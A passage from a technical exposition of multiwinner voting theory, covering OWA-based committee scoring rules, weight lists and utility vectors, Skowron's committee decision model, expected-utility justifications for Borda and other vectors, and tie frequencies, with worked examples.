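Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, derives weights from what a committee does after the election. In the voting committee model, the elected members vote on each of a series of yes-or-no issues. Each voter considers some issues important, and her satisfaction is the probability that the committee decides those issues her way. The best committee is the one with the highest total satisfaction across voters.

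In the simplest version, each voter has a single important issue, knows how every candidate would vote on it, and approves exactly the candidates who agree with her. The right weights depend on how the committee makes decisions. If it decides by majority and k is odd, a voter gets her way exactly when she approves at least (k + 1)/2 members. The middle entry in her sorted list of ones and zeros is 1 in just those cases, so median weights measure her satisfaction exactly. Under random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen member decides each issue alone, her chance of getting her way is the share of members she approves, so constant weights are right. Random dictatorship also describes a body whose members handle cases individually, when nobody knows in advance who will get which case.

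Skowron gives an example with six voters, eight candidates and three seats. The best committee satisfies five voters if it decides by majority, but only four on average under random dictatorship. With different ballots, the best committee satisfies only two voters by majority, but 2⅔ on average under random dictatorship. Skowron therefore suggests using the ballots to choose both the committee and its decision procedure.

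Unanimity is more complicated because the right weights depend on whether a voter wants to block proposals or pass them. A proposal passes only if every member supports it, so a voter who wants to block one needs just one ally on the committee. First-only weights are right for her, and if all voters want to block, Chamberlin-Courant is the best rule. A voter who wants a proposal to pass needs every member on her side, so last-only weights are right for her. Approval ballots don't distinguish these two kinds of voter. Suppose there are two seats, one voter approves c1 and c2, and another approves only c3. If both want to block something, {c1, c3} satisfies both. If both want something to pass, {c1, c2} satisfies one voter and every other committee satisfies nobody. The case for Chamberlin-Courant under unanimity therefore holds only where wrongly changing the status quo is much worse than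 wrongly keeping it, as with a jury that can convict.

Median weights do not protect minorities. Jaworski and Skowron (2022), in *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality*, consider a society in which 60% of voters approve one set of candidates and 40% approve another. A proportional committee gives the smaller group 40% of the seats, but if it decides by majority, almost all its decisions may please only the larger group. Under median weights, every committee on which the larger group has a majority gets the same score, whether the smaller group holds 40% of the seats or none. Jaworski and Skowron note that similar reasoning has led people to propose giving small groups more seats than their share, as the European Parliament does.

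The median result also depends on voters knowing how candidates will vote. Skowron extends the model to approval voters who are less sure. An approved member agrees with the voter on an important issue with probability p, and any other member with probability 1 − p. For every decision procedure that treats yes and no alike, some list of weights is still optimal. Each weight is the increase in the voter's chance of getting her way when she approves one more member. (The paper's formula for the first weight leaves out the subtraction of her chance with no approved members, which matters unless that chance is zero.)

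With three seats, majority decisions and p = 0.8, a voter gets her way with probability 0.104, 0.296, 0.704 or 0.896 if she approves none, one, two or three members. The weights are the differences between successive probabilities: 0.192, 0.408 and 0.192. With p = 0.55 they are nearly constant, at 0.0495, 0.0505 and 0.0495. The less a voter can predict, the less it matters to her whether a member completes a majority. If voters can give different probabilities to different candidates, OWA rules are no longer general enough, because the chance of a majority depends on products of those probabilities. The exception is random dictatorship, for which constant weights remain optimal.

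### Simulated committees

Skowron also ran simulations in which voters' opinions are related to each other. Each simulation placed 500 voters and 500 candidates uniformly at random on a line from 0 to 1, such as a left-right spectrum, and gave each voter an issue at her own position. A person supported an issue with probability 1 − rd, where d is her distance from it and r is a number drawn for each issue between 1.5 and 2.5. A higher r makes an issue less popular. Three rules each elected a committee of 51 members. One used constant weights, one used harmonic weights (PAV) and one used first-only weights (Chamberlin-Courant). A voter's utility for a candidate fell with the distance between them. Skowron built the PAV and Chamberlin-Courant committees one member at a time, always adding the candidate who raised the score most. For comparison, a single centrist and the whole electorate also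 decided the issues. Skowron repeated the experiment 500 times and recorded how often each voter got her way.

Under majority decisions, the PAV committee served every voter better than the single centrist did. The three elected committees and the full electorate gave almost the same total satisfaction, but Chamberlin-Courant spread it more evenly, while constant weights and PAV favoured voters near the centre. Majority decisions did better on average than random dictatorship. In a second version, where voters ignored issues on which they were nearly indifferent, total satisfaction under Chamberlin-Courant was 4% higher than under constant weights.

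Skowron then used real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of more than 300 preference datasets, leaving out those with too few voters or candidates. These simulations used Borda utilities, measured distances between people by comparing their rankings, and ran ten times for each dataset. On this data, Chamberlin-Courant did best on both total satisfaction and how evenly it was spread. Skowron calls its lead over PAV somewhat surprising.

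This is weaker evidence against PAV than it may seem. The 4% lead is over constant weights, and the paper gives no such figure for PAV. PAV is also a rule for approval ballots, while these simulations applied its harmonic weights to graded utilities. On a line from 0 to 1, a centrist is at most half the line away from any voter, so every voter gives centrists fairly high utilities, and any rule that counts several members per voter tends to elect many of them. Chamberlin-Courant spreads its members along the line instead, so the committee resembles the electorate and its majority votes resemble referendums. The comparison did not include the median weights that are optimal in the simplest version of the model.

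Another of Skowron's examples shows that a spread-out committee can also do worse. A third of the voters are on the left, a third in the centre and a third on the right. If the committee has one member from each camp, left and right voters get their way half the time and centrists three quarters of the time. If it has three centrists, left and right voters still get their way half the time, but centrists always get theirs.

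### One list of weights for different voters

One objection is that voters differ, yet the rule, as Xia defines it, applies the same list of weights to all of them. For example, some passengers sleep through the flight and others watch three films. Faliszewski and colleagues concede that a real shop would probably have a mixture of customers, but treat the matter as "beyond our study".

Suppose an airline has room for three films. Five passengers like only thrillers and watch one film each, while four like only comedies and watch as many as they can. One thriller and two comedies lead to 5 + 8 = 13 viewings, more than any other selection. But if the rule uses the same weights for every passenger, with a utility of 1 for each film a passenger likes, this selection scores $9w_1+4w_2$, while two thrillers and one comedy score $9w_1+5w_2$, so no list of non-negative weights can make the selection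 with the most viewings win outright.

The example works because the passengers' habits are related to their tastes. If the two are unrelated, a single list is enough. Suppose every passenger, whatever she likes, has a 5/9 chance of watching one film and a 4/9 chance of watching all three. The score is linear in the weights, so the expected benefit from any selection equals its score under the average list, (1, 4/9, 4/9). A designer then needs only a good estimate of the average list.

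Where habits and tastes are related, each voter can have her own list of weights. The algorithms of Gupta and colleagues allow this for approval ballots, provided that no voter's weights increase. *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the exact winner efficiently with personal weights when each voter and candidate can be matched to an interval on a line, so that voters approve exactly the candidates whose intervals overlap their own.

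Computation is therefore not always an obstacle, but personal weights raise the same fairness question as unnormalised utilities. A voter with the list (1, 1, 1) can add up to three points to a committee's score, while a voter with (1, 0, 0) can add at most one. In the airline example, the smaller group gets two of the three films because its members watch more films.

A designer can instead defend a common list of weights as a way to treat voters equally, and ask people which outcomes they consider good. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) applies this approach to participatory budgeting, in which voters decide how to spend a shared budget. In its experiments, non-experts chose the most appropriate set of projects, sometimes knowing every voter's utilities and sometimes seeing only approval ballots.

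## Turning rankings into utilities with one fixed vector

The weights need utilities to multiply, and a ranking doesn't contain any. In the ordinal OWA rule, as Xia defines it, they come from the intrinsic utility vector $u=(u_1,\dots,u_m)$. The candidate in place r of a voter's ranking gets the utility $u_r$, whoever the voter and the candidate are. The rule then proceeds exactly like the cardinal rule. If $r_i^{(j)}(S)$ is the place where voter i ranks her j-th favourite member of committee S, the score of S is

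$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,u_{r_i^{(j)}(S)}.$$

The vector should never increase from one place to the next, because otherwise a voter could help a candidate by ranking him lower.

In the election with six voters and three seats, voters 1 to 3 rank the candidates a1, a2, a3, a5, a6, a4. Four vectors convert this ranking as follows:

| Vector | a1 | a2 | a3 | a5 | a6 | a4 |
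|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-approval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steeply falling | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose all committee members count equally, and compare {a1, a4, a6}, which contains these three voters' favourite and two least favourite candidates, with {a2, a3, a5}. Each of the three voters gives the second committee more points under the Borda vector (9 to 6) and the 3-approval vector (2 to 1), but gives the first committee more under the plurality vector (1 to 0) and the steep vector (17 to 14).

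The Borda row contains the same numbers these voters reported in the cardinal version of the election. Skowron and colleagues built the whole table from three rankings in this way, so the ordinal rule with the Borda vector and weights (2, 1, 0) also elects {a1, a2, a6}. However, voter 6 can no longer change the winner by multiplying her utilities by 10, since her ranking would stay the same.

### What the conversion assumes

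After the conversion, every voter has the same m numbers in some order. All voters therefore have the same total, range and variance, so the normalisation methods that gave conflicting results for voter 6 have no differences left to correct. Whatever the weights, the most and the least that a voter can add to a committee's score are also the same for every voter.

The drawback is that all voters also get the same gaps between places. The two airline passengers who valued five films at 10, 9, 3, 1, 0 and at 10, 3, 2, 1, 0 both get 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 from the Borda vector. For the first passenger, the drop from her favourite film to her second choice is a tenth of the difference between her best and worst films. For the second passenger, it is seven tenths. Under the Borda vector, it is a quarter for both. A voter who is indifferent between two candidates still has to rank one above the other, and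 the higher-ranked candidate then gets a full gap more utility.

Turning rankings into utilities with one fixed vector therefore still involves comparing strengths of preference between people. The designer makes this comparison instead of the voters, by deciding that one person's step from first to second place matters exactly as much as anyone else's. This is easy to defend as a way of treating voters equally, but it almost certainly misdescribes how strongly some of them feel.

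### Which changes to the vector matter

Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, never changes the winner. As under the cardinal rule, multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor only changes the unit, and adding a constant changes every committee's score by the same amount, here $nb\sum_j w_j$.

A designer can therefore set the first entry to 1 and the last to 0, which leaves m − 2 numbers to choose. The Borda vector for six candidates, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0), becomes (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0). Squaring the original entries gives (25, 16, 9, 4, 1, 0), which is not equivalent because the gaps between entries no longer have the same proportions.

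Faliszewski and colleagues prove a converse for committee scoring rules, the wider class of rules that score a committee by its members' positions in each ranking. If two such rules elect the same committees in every election, then for each number of candidates and seats, one scoring function equals the other multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. So if two scoring functions are not related in this way, the rules give different results in some election. With one seat and three candidates, suppose six voters rank them a, b, c and four rank them c, b, a. Under the vector (1, 0.5, 0), a gets 6 points, b 5 and c 4, so a wins. Under (1, 0.7, 0), b gets 7 points and wins.

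For an ordinal OWA rule, the converse has a useful consequence. Take two committees that differ in a single member, whom a voter ranks in place r in one case and r + 1 in the other. If this member is her j-th favourite in both committees, her two scores differ by

$$w_j\,(u_r-u_{r+1}).$$

Two pairs of weights and vectors define the same rule only if all these products stay in the same proportions. If the weights are fixed and positive and there are fewer seats than candidates, every gap in the vector has to change by the same factor, so replacing u with au + b is the only change that keeps the same rule.

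When some weights are zero, there is more freedom to change the vector or the weights without changing the rule. Under Chamberlin-Courant with six candidates and three seats, only a voter's favourite committee member counts, and she cannot rank that member lower than fourth. The last two entries of the vector are never used, so (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) define the same rule, because their first four entries differ by a constant. Under SNTV, the weights can vary instead. Only one candidate can be a voter's first choice, so with the plurality vector, every list with a positive first weight gives the same result.

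### Approval ballots and the t-approval vector

Approval ballots and the t-approval vector both give utilities of 1 and 0. The t-approval vector gives a 1 to exactly t candidates for every voter, while an approval ballot lets each voter decide how many candidates to mark.

Suppose four voters fill two seats with the harmonic weights (1, 1/2). Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d and approve only a. The fourth ranks them c, d, a, b and approves only c. On their approval ballots, {a, c} wins with 4 points, ahead of {a, b} and {a, d} with 3 each. If the voters submit rankings instead and the designer uses the 2-approval vector, b also gets utility 1 from each of the first three voters. {a, b} then wins with 4.5 points to 4 for {a, c}, although no voter approves of b.

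The plurality vector would restore {a, c} here, since every voter approves exactly one candidate. When voters approve different numbers of candidates, no single value of t reproduces their ballots. Proportional approval voting is therefore a cardinal rule when voters may approve any number of candidates, with each voter supplying her own list of zeros and ones. Faliszewski and colleagues fit it into their framework for rankings by fixing t in advance. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* does the same with t set to the number of seats, k, and notes that the result differs from Thiele's rule because each voter must approve exactly k candidates.

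Fixing t also gives every voter the same maximum influence on a committee's score. When voters choose how many candidates to approve, with three seats and harmonic weights, a voter who approves one candidate can add at most 1 point, while a voter who approves three can add up to 11/6. Whether equal influence is an improvement depends on whether the number of approvals reflects the voter's actual preferences. If she approves one candidate because she could tolerate only that one, setting t above 1 counts her as supporting candidates she doesn't support.

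### Deriving the vector from expected utilities

Suppose voters have numerical utilities, but the designer sees only their rankings. A natural aim is to elect the committee with the highest expected welfare given those rankings. Here welfare means the score that the cardinal rule would compute from the true utilities, so the weights must accurately describe how voters benefit from a committee.

Assume that, once all the rankings are known, the expected utility of the candidate in place r is some number $\mu_r$, which is the same for every voter and does not depend on which candidate holds that place. Then

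$$\mathbb{E}[\text{welfare}(S)\mid\text{rankings}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,\mu_{r_i^{(j)}(S)}.$$

This is the ordinal rule's score with $u=\mu$, the vector of expected utilities. With this vector, the rule therefore elects a committee with the highest expected welfare in every election, and no other way of using the rankings can do better on average.

The argument works for any weights because the ranking determines which weight each member gets. Only the utilities are uncertain, and the score is linear in them, so the expected score is the same weighted sum of the expected utilities. This holds even if a voter's utilities depend on each other. The argument would fail if her benefit were, say, the square root of her total, because the spread of her possible utilities would then matter as well as their average.

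With one seat, the weights have no effect and the ordinal rule becomes a positional scoring rule, which gives each candidate a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. Two groups independently proved the result for this case. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) assumes that every voter's utility for every candidate is a separate draw from one distribution. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) assumes only that voters are independent and that the distribution is neutral, meaning that swapping the candidates' names leaves it unchanged. Neutrality allows a voter's own utilities to depend on each other. For example, if her utilities must add up to 1, a high utility for one candidate leaves less for the others, but the distribution can still be neutral.

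### Four distributions and their vectors

With four candidates and utilities drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected utilities from first to last place are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Boutilier and colleagues explain this with a circle. Five points placed at random on a circle divide it into five arcs with the same expected length. Cutting the circle at one of the points turns it into a line from 0 to 1, with the other four points as the utilities. Each gap on the line, including the two at the ends, therefore has an expected length of 1/5. Subtracting 0.2 from each expected utility and multiplying by 5 gives (3, 2, 1, 0), the Borda vector. The same argument works for any number of candidates.

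An exponential distribution suits voters who find most candidates mediocre and occasionally find one superb. Its density is highest at zero and falls steadily, and utilities have no upper limit. If the mean is 1, the lowest of four draws is 1/4 on average. If an exponential draw is known to exceed some value, its expected excess over that value is still 1, so the average gaps between successive draws, from lowest to highest, are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The expected utilities are about 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, which are equivalent to (11, 5, 2, 0).

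The table adds two other distributions. In one, the density increases linearly as utility goes from 0 to 1, so high utilities are more common than low ones. In the other, a voter either likes a candidate (utility 1) or doesn't (utility 0), each with probability one half, and she ranks the candidates within each group at random.

| Distribution of utilities | Expected utilities by place | Equivalent vector |
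|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| Exponential | 2.08, 1.08, 0.58, 0.25 | (11, 5, 2, 0) |
| Rising density | 0.89, 0.76, 0.61, 0.41 | (19, 14, 8, 0) |
| Like or dislike | 0.94, 0.69, 0.31, 0.06 | (7, 5, 2, 0) |

If a voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d and two equally weighted members are elected, her preference between {a, d} and {b, c} depends on the vector. The uniform and like-or-dislike vectors give the two committees equal utility. The exponential vector favours {a, d} by 11 to 7, and the vector for the rising density favours {b, c} by 22 to 19.

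Apesteguia and colleagues prove the general pattern. If the density falls, the gaps in the best vector are largest near the top, as in the plurality vector. If it rises, they are largest near the bottom, as when voters name only the candidate they like least. This is because draws crowd together where the density is high, so neighbouring places in that part of the ranking are worth nearly the same. Apesteguia and colleagues also describe two mixed cases. The large gaps are at both ends of the ranking when most utilities are in the middle, as in a bell curve, and in the middle of the ranking when opinions are polarised.

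This gives the Borda vector a better justification than its simplicity. It is the right choice if we have no reason to expect utilities to cluster anywhere on the scale. The same reasoning explains why the Borda gap between two candidates grows with the number of candidates a voter ranks between them, because under independent draws each candidate in between is evidence that the two are far apart. But this inference is wrong when the draws are not independent. If a party nominates three nearly identical people and a voter ranks all of them between a and b, they are much weaker evidence of a large gap between her utilities for a and b than three unrelated candidates would be.

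### When one vector is not enough

If voters are independent and the distribution is neutral, every ranking is equally likely for every voter, an assumption known as impartial culture. Boutilier and colleagues call this unrealistic, which seems right because real elections have popular and unpopular candidates. The derivation for committees doesn't need impartial culture. It works for any distribution of rankings, provided that the expected utility at each place is the same for all voters and candidates.

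That condition can still fail. Suppose people who rank a famous film first value it at 10 on average, while people who rank an obscure film first value it at 6. A rule that maximised expected welfare would then give the famous film more points for each first place. Few designers would accept this in a political election, because voters expect the rule to treat candidates equally. In elections, neutrality is therefore better understood as a fairness requirement than as a claim about utilities.

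As with a common list of weights, differences between voters matter only if they are related to the rankings; otherwise the average vector is still optimal. If the passengers who care most about films also prefer thrillers, a common vector gives thrillers too little weight.

A designer can estimate the vector by asking a sample of voters for numerical utilities, sorting each voter's numbers from highest to lowest and averaging the numbers at each position. For the two passengers with utilities 10, 9, 3, 1, 0 and 10, 3, 2, 1, 0, the average is (10, 6, 2.5, 1, 0). The averaging requires a common scale, so the dispute over normalisation arises again, but only for the sample. The designer then applies the estimated vector to every voter.

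### Choosing a vector without knowing the distribution

A designer who expects to use a rule for many years may not want it to depend on one estimate of the distribution. For single-winner elections, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, propose a vector that does not. In binomial voting, the candidate in place r receives

$$\sum_{\ell=r}^{m}\binom{m}{\ell}$$

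points. For four candidates, the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1, which is equivalent to the like-or-dislike vector (7, 5, 2, 0). This is no coincidence. Dividing the points by $2^m$ gives the probability $b_r$ that at least r of m fair coins land heads, and each independent draw is at or above the median of its distribution with a probability of at least one half.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that if utilities are drawn independently from a distribution between 0 and 1 with median ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the highest possible expected welfare, whatever the rankings are. With a median of 0.5, this guarantees only a quarter of the optimum. But the guarantee covers every distribution with that median, and binomial voting can do much better for a particular one. For example, with uniform utilities and four candidates, the binomial vector is close to the optimal Borda vector.

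A short argument extends the guarantee to committees, provided that the weights never increase. A voter's expected utility for her r-th choice is at least $\nu b_r$. It is also at most $b_r+\nu(1-b_r)$, because utilities above the median are at most 1 and all others are at most ν. Let B(S) be the score of committee S with the vector b, and let W be n times the sum of the weights. The entries of b average one half, and the larger weights go to the larger entries, so a committee drawn at random has an average score of at least W/2. The committee with the highest score, S*, must do at least as well. Its expected welfare is at least νB(S*), while no committee's expected welfare exceeds

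$$(1-\nu)B(S^*)+\nu W\le(1+\nu)B(S^*).$$

The ratio is at least ν/(1 + ν), which is never below ν/2.

With many candidates, the binomial vector is almost flat at both ends. For 100 candidates, the first 40 places are worth more than 98% of the maximum and the last 40 less than 2%. A voter's opinion of which candidate is best then hardly counts. That seems a lot to give up for not having to know the distribution, particularly under weights that count only her favourite committee member.

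### How much the right vector gains

The derivation assumes that welfare is the sum of the voters' utilities. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extends the single-winner result to other kinds of welfare, including Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities and so favours outcomes that leave nobody with very little. For Nash welfare, the best vector consists of the expected logarithms of the utilities, at least when there are many voters. With four candidates and uniform utilities, this vector is equivalent to (11, 9, 6, 0), whereas Borda's is (3, 2, 1, 0). Its largest gap is at the bottom because keeping a voter from her worst outcome matters most. The same distribution of utilities can therefore justify different vectors, depending on how much the designer cares about equality between voters.

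In Armstrong and Mattei's experiments, optimal vectors often give substantially higher welfare than standard ones. Their theory shows that this advantage is limited in large electorates when voters are independent and the distribution is neutral. All candidates then have nearly the same average utility, so it matters little who wins. With $n$ voters, the difference in average welfare between two scoring rules shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

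Boutilier and colleagues tested several vectors on real ratings of jokes. They used the eight most-rated jokes and the 50,699 people who had rated all eight. They then searched for the vector that gave the highest total rating on 100 training elections with 100 voters each, and found (0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0). The two large gaps between consecutive values are at the ends, which is the shape Apesteguia and colleagues predict when most utilities are in the middle.

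On 406 new elections, however, the fitted vector did slightly worse than Borda, which Boutilier and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training data. The best joke's total rating was on average less than 0.9% higher than the winner's with each of the fitted, Borda and (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) vectors, and 1.13% higher with the 3-approval vector.

These differences look smaller than they are because the experiment added 10 to every rating, moving the scale from between −10 and 10 to between 0 and 20, which brings such ratios closer to 1. Each election also had only one winner. The results suggest that small errors in the vector matter little when choosing a single joke, but they are weak evidence about committees, where the vector also affects how a rule weighs one voter's favourite against another voter's second and third choices.

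### Named rules as pairs of weights and vectors

Many familiar rules combine one of a few lists of weights with one of a few vectors. Faliszewski and colleagues report that Puerto Rico elects members of parliament by SNTV, many countries use Bloc in local elections, and the Eurovision Song Contest picks its finalists with a system very close to k-Borda. Harmonic Borda combines harmonic weights with the Borda vector. A more general version uses the weights $1, 1/2^q, 1/3^q$ and so on, which give k-Borda when q is 0 and approach Chamberlin-Courant as q grows. The Perfectionist rule suits the snobbish T-shirt customer.

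Bloc does not fit the idea of intrinsic utility well. With three seats, a voter's fourth choice is worth 0 to her, but with four seats that candidate is worth as much as her favourite, although neither the candidates nor her opinion of them has changed. It is more natural to see Bloc's vector as a limit on how many names a voter may write down. The Borda and plurality vectors avoid this problem because they do not depend on the number of seats.

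The last column of the table shows the points a committee gets from a voter who ranks its three members first, third and fourth among six candidates:

| Rule | Weights w | Vector u | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | (1, 0, ..., 0), or any list with a positive first weight | Plurality | 1 |
| Bloc | (1, 1, ..., 1) | k-approval | 2 |
| k-Borda | (1, 1, ..., 1) | Borda | 10 |
| Chamberlin-Courant | (1, 0, ..., 0) | Borda | 5 |
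| Chamberlin-Courant with k-approval | (1, 0, ..., 0) | k-approval | 1 |
| Harmonic Borda | (1, 1/2, ..., 1/k) | Borda | 7.17 |
| PAV with a fixed number of approvals, here t = 3 | (1, 1/2, ..., 1/k) | t-approval | 1.5 |
| Perfectionist | (0, ..., 0, 1) | k-approval | 0 |
| PAV on free approval ballots | (1, 1/2, ..., 1/k) | None: each voter supplies zeros and ones | Depends on whom she approves |

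## How the elected committee changes with the weights and the vector

Once the voters have submitted their rankings, the winner depends only on the weights and the vector. The six voters from the earlier election show what each choice does. Three voters rank the candidates a1, a2, a3, a5, a6, a4. Two rank them a6, a1, a4, a3, a5, a2, and one ranks them a5, a4, a2, a3, a6, a1. With three seats to fill, the winning committees and their scores are:

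| Vector | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 1, 0) | Weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | {a1, a2, a3}, 53 points | {a1, a2, a6}, 77 points | {a1, a5, a6}, 30 points |
| 3-approval | {a1, a2, a3} and {a1, a2, a4} tie, 12 points | {a1, a2, a4}, 18 points | 17 of the 20 committees tie, 6 points |
| Plurality | {a1, a5, a6}, 6 points | {a1, a5, a6}, 12 points | {a1, a5, a6}, 6 points |

The Borda row matches the earlier results from numerical ballots.

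With the 3-approval vector and equal weights, a1 appears in five voters' top threes, a2 in four, and a3 and a4 in three each, so a3 and a4 tie for the last seat. The weights (2, 1, 0) break this tie. A voter contributes 2 points if the committee contains one of her top three candidates and 3 points if it contains two or more. The committee {a1, a2, a4} contains two of every voter's top three, so it gets the maximum of 18. The committee {a1, a2, a3} gets only 15, because it contains all of the top three for three voters, for whom the third member adds no points, and only one of the top three for the other three voters.

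With weights (1, 0, 0), a committee satisfies a voter if it includes at least one of that voter's top three candidates. Only {a4, a5, a6}, {a2, a3, a5} and {a1, a3, a6} fail to do this for every voter, so the other 17 committees tie for first. The plurality row is SNTV, so the weights don't affect the result there.

In the left-hand column, the weights stay equal and only the vector changes. Whether a2 or a6 wins a seat depends on how much a first place is worth compared with a second or third. Three voters rank a2 second, one ranks it third and two rank it last. Two voters rank a6 first and four rank it fifth. So a2 leads by 15 points to 14 under Borda and by 4 to 2 under 3-approval, but a6 leads by 2 to 0 under plurality.

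In the right-hand column, Borda and plurality elect the same committee. Only a1, a5 and a6 come first on any ballot, and there are enough seats for all three. With weights (1, 0, 0), any vector that gives more to first place than to second therefore elects them all. Faliszewski and colleagues call this property narrow-top consistency. If a fourth candidate came first on some ballots, at least one voter's favourite would not be elected, and the rest of the vector could then affect which committee wins.

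### Why some combinations tie so often

The 17 tied committees differ widely. {a1, a2, a4} contains two of every voter's top three candidates and {a3, a5, a6} contains only one, but both score 6. With this vector and these weights, a committee's score is a whole number from 0 to 6, so some of the 20 committees must tie. Even a tiny second weight, as in (1, 0.01, 0), would make {a1, a2, a4} the only winner.

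Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, measured how often such ties occur with approval ballots. They generated elections with 30 candidates, five seats and between 20 and 100 voters, with 1,000 elections for each number of voters. Some ballots came from statistical models, and others from votes on public projects in Warsaw. Depending on the rule and the number of voters, between about 5% and nearly 100% of elections had more than one winning committee. Of the three rules that differ only in their weights, Chamberlin-Courant produced ties most often. The rule with constant weights often came second, and the rule with harmonic weights usually produced fewer ties.

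Concentrated weights are therefore only part of the explanation. With constant weights, approval scores are also whole numbers, so two candidates competing for the last seat can easily have the same total. Harmonic weights produce fractions such as 1½ and 1⅚, which allow more distinct committee scores.

Ties are less common with the Borda vector, but their frequency still depends on the weights. In *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant*, Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) generated 30,000 elections with ten voters, ten candidates and four seats, drawing every ranking at random. Chamberlin-Courant produced an average of 2.1 winning committees per election and a maximum of 28, while k-Borda produced an average of 1.2 and a maximum of 10. Small changes to the weights removed almost all of these ties. With weights of 1, 1/2⁵, 1/3⁵ and 1/4⁵, which are close to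 those of Chamberlin-Courant, the average was 1.00016 and no election had more than two winning committees.

Elections with a single winner show the effect of the vector alone, because the weights play no part in them. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) compares rules on real rankings from PrefLib. The Borda vector produced ties in 1.6% of elections, while the veto vector, which gives one point to every candidate except the one a voter ranks last, produced ties in 31.3%. Most of the veto ties came from elections with more candidates than voters, in which several candidates are usually not ranked last by any voter.

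### Classes of rules that fix the weights or the vector

Researchers group many of these rules into classes. Two of the classes fix the weights and leave the vector open, while the other fixes the vector and leaves the weights open:

| Class | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly separable | Constant weights | The vector | SNTV, Bloc, k-Borda |
| Representation-focused | Weights (1, 0, ..., 0) | The vector | Chamberlin-Courant with any vector, SNTV |
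| Top-k-counting | The k-approval vector | The weights | Bloc, PAV with k approvals, Perfectionist, Chamberlin-Courant with k-approval |

In the grid, these classes are the left-hand column, the right-hand column and the middle row. Elkind and colleagues identified the first two in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*. A weakly separable rule scores each candidate independently of the other committee members and elects the k candidates with the highest scores. Under a representation-focused rule, a voter's score for a committee depends only on the rank of her favourite member. Under a top-k-counting rule, it depends only on how many members she ranks in her top k. If a voter with s members in her top k contributes g(s) points, the weight for position j is g(j) − g(j − 1), the number of points the j-th such member adds.

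Faliszewski and colleagues prove that each pair of classes has exactly one rule in common, apart from the trivial rule that always declares a tie between all committees. Bloc is the only one that is both weakly separable and top-k-counting. Chamberlin-Courant with the k-approval vector is the only one that is both representation-focused and top-k-counting. SNTV is the only one that is both weakly separable and representation-focused. This last result is more surprising, because those two classes seem to require different weights.

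Suppose a rule is both weakly separable and representation-focused, and there are at least two seats and more candidates than seats. Two scoring functions for the same rule can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so we can choose one function that has both forms. Take two committees that both contain a voter's first choice and differ in one other member, whom she ranks in place $r$ in one committee and place $s$ in the other. The representation-focused form gives the committees equal scores because her favourite member is the same in both. In the weakly separable form, the scores differ by $u_r-u_s$, so $u_r=u_s$. This holds for any two places below the first, so all of those places have the same value. If the rule is not trivial, first place must be worth more, so the vector is equivalent to plurality and the rule is SNTV.

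The argument needs at least two seats, because with one seat there is only one weight and every positional scoring rule belongs to both classes. Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi note in *The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules* that Chamberlin-Courant is then the Borda rule. If all but one of the candidates are elected, Chamberlin-Courant elects the same committees as SNTV. A voter loses a point only if the excluded candidate is her first choice, so the rule excludes whoever has the fewest first places. The choice between these rules therefore matters most for committees of intermediate size.

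### What the classes guarantee

Weakly separable rules are the only committee scoring rules that satisfy non-crossing monotonicity. This property requires that a winning committee still wins if a voter moves one of its members up her ranking without passing another member. With constant weights, the winning committee gains as much from the move as any other committee can, so it still wins. Under Chamberlin-Courant, the winning committee may gain nothing, because the voter already has a member she prefers to the promoted candidate. A rival committee in which the promoted candidate is her favourite does gain, and it may overtake the winner.

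If the vector also stays the same for every number of seats, as it does for SNTV and k-Borda, no winner loses their place when a seat is added. Bloc lacks this guarantee because its vector changes with the number of seats. Suppose a coin toss breaks the three-seat Bloc tie in the six-voter election in favour of {a1, a2, a4}. With a fourth seat, Bloc elects {a1, a2, a3, a5}, so a4 loses their place.

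The fixed-majority criterion requires that if more than half the voters have the same k candidates in their top k places, in any order, those candidates win. *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2018) proves that among committee scoring rules only top-k-counting rules can satisfy this criterion, at least when there are twice as many candidates as seats. A top-k-counting rule satisfies it if the weights never decrease, but violates it if they never increase and are not constant.

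If a seventh voter ranks the candidates a1, a2, a3, a5, a6, a4, then four of the seven voters have a1, a2 and a3 as their top three. Bloc elects these three by 15 points to 14 for {a1, a2, a4}. With the same vector and weights (2, 1, 0), {a1, a2, a4} still wins, by 21 to 18, because the majority's third favourite adds nothing to the score. Whether failing to elect the majority's top three is a fault depends on the election, because the criterion gives a bare majority every seat. That may suit a cabinet, but it is a poor way to fill a parliament.

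### Four rules and four separate committees

Changing only the weights or only the vector can replace every member of a committee. *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule* gives an example with eight voters, eight candidates and two seats:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
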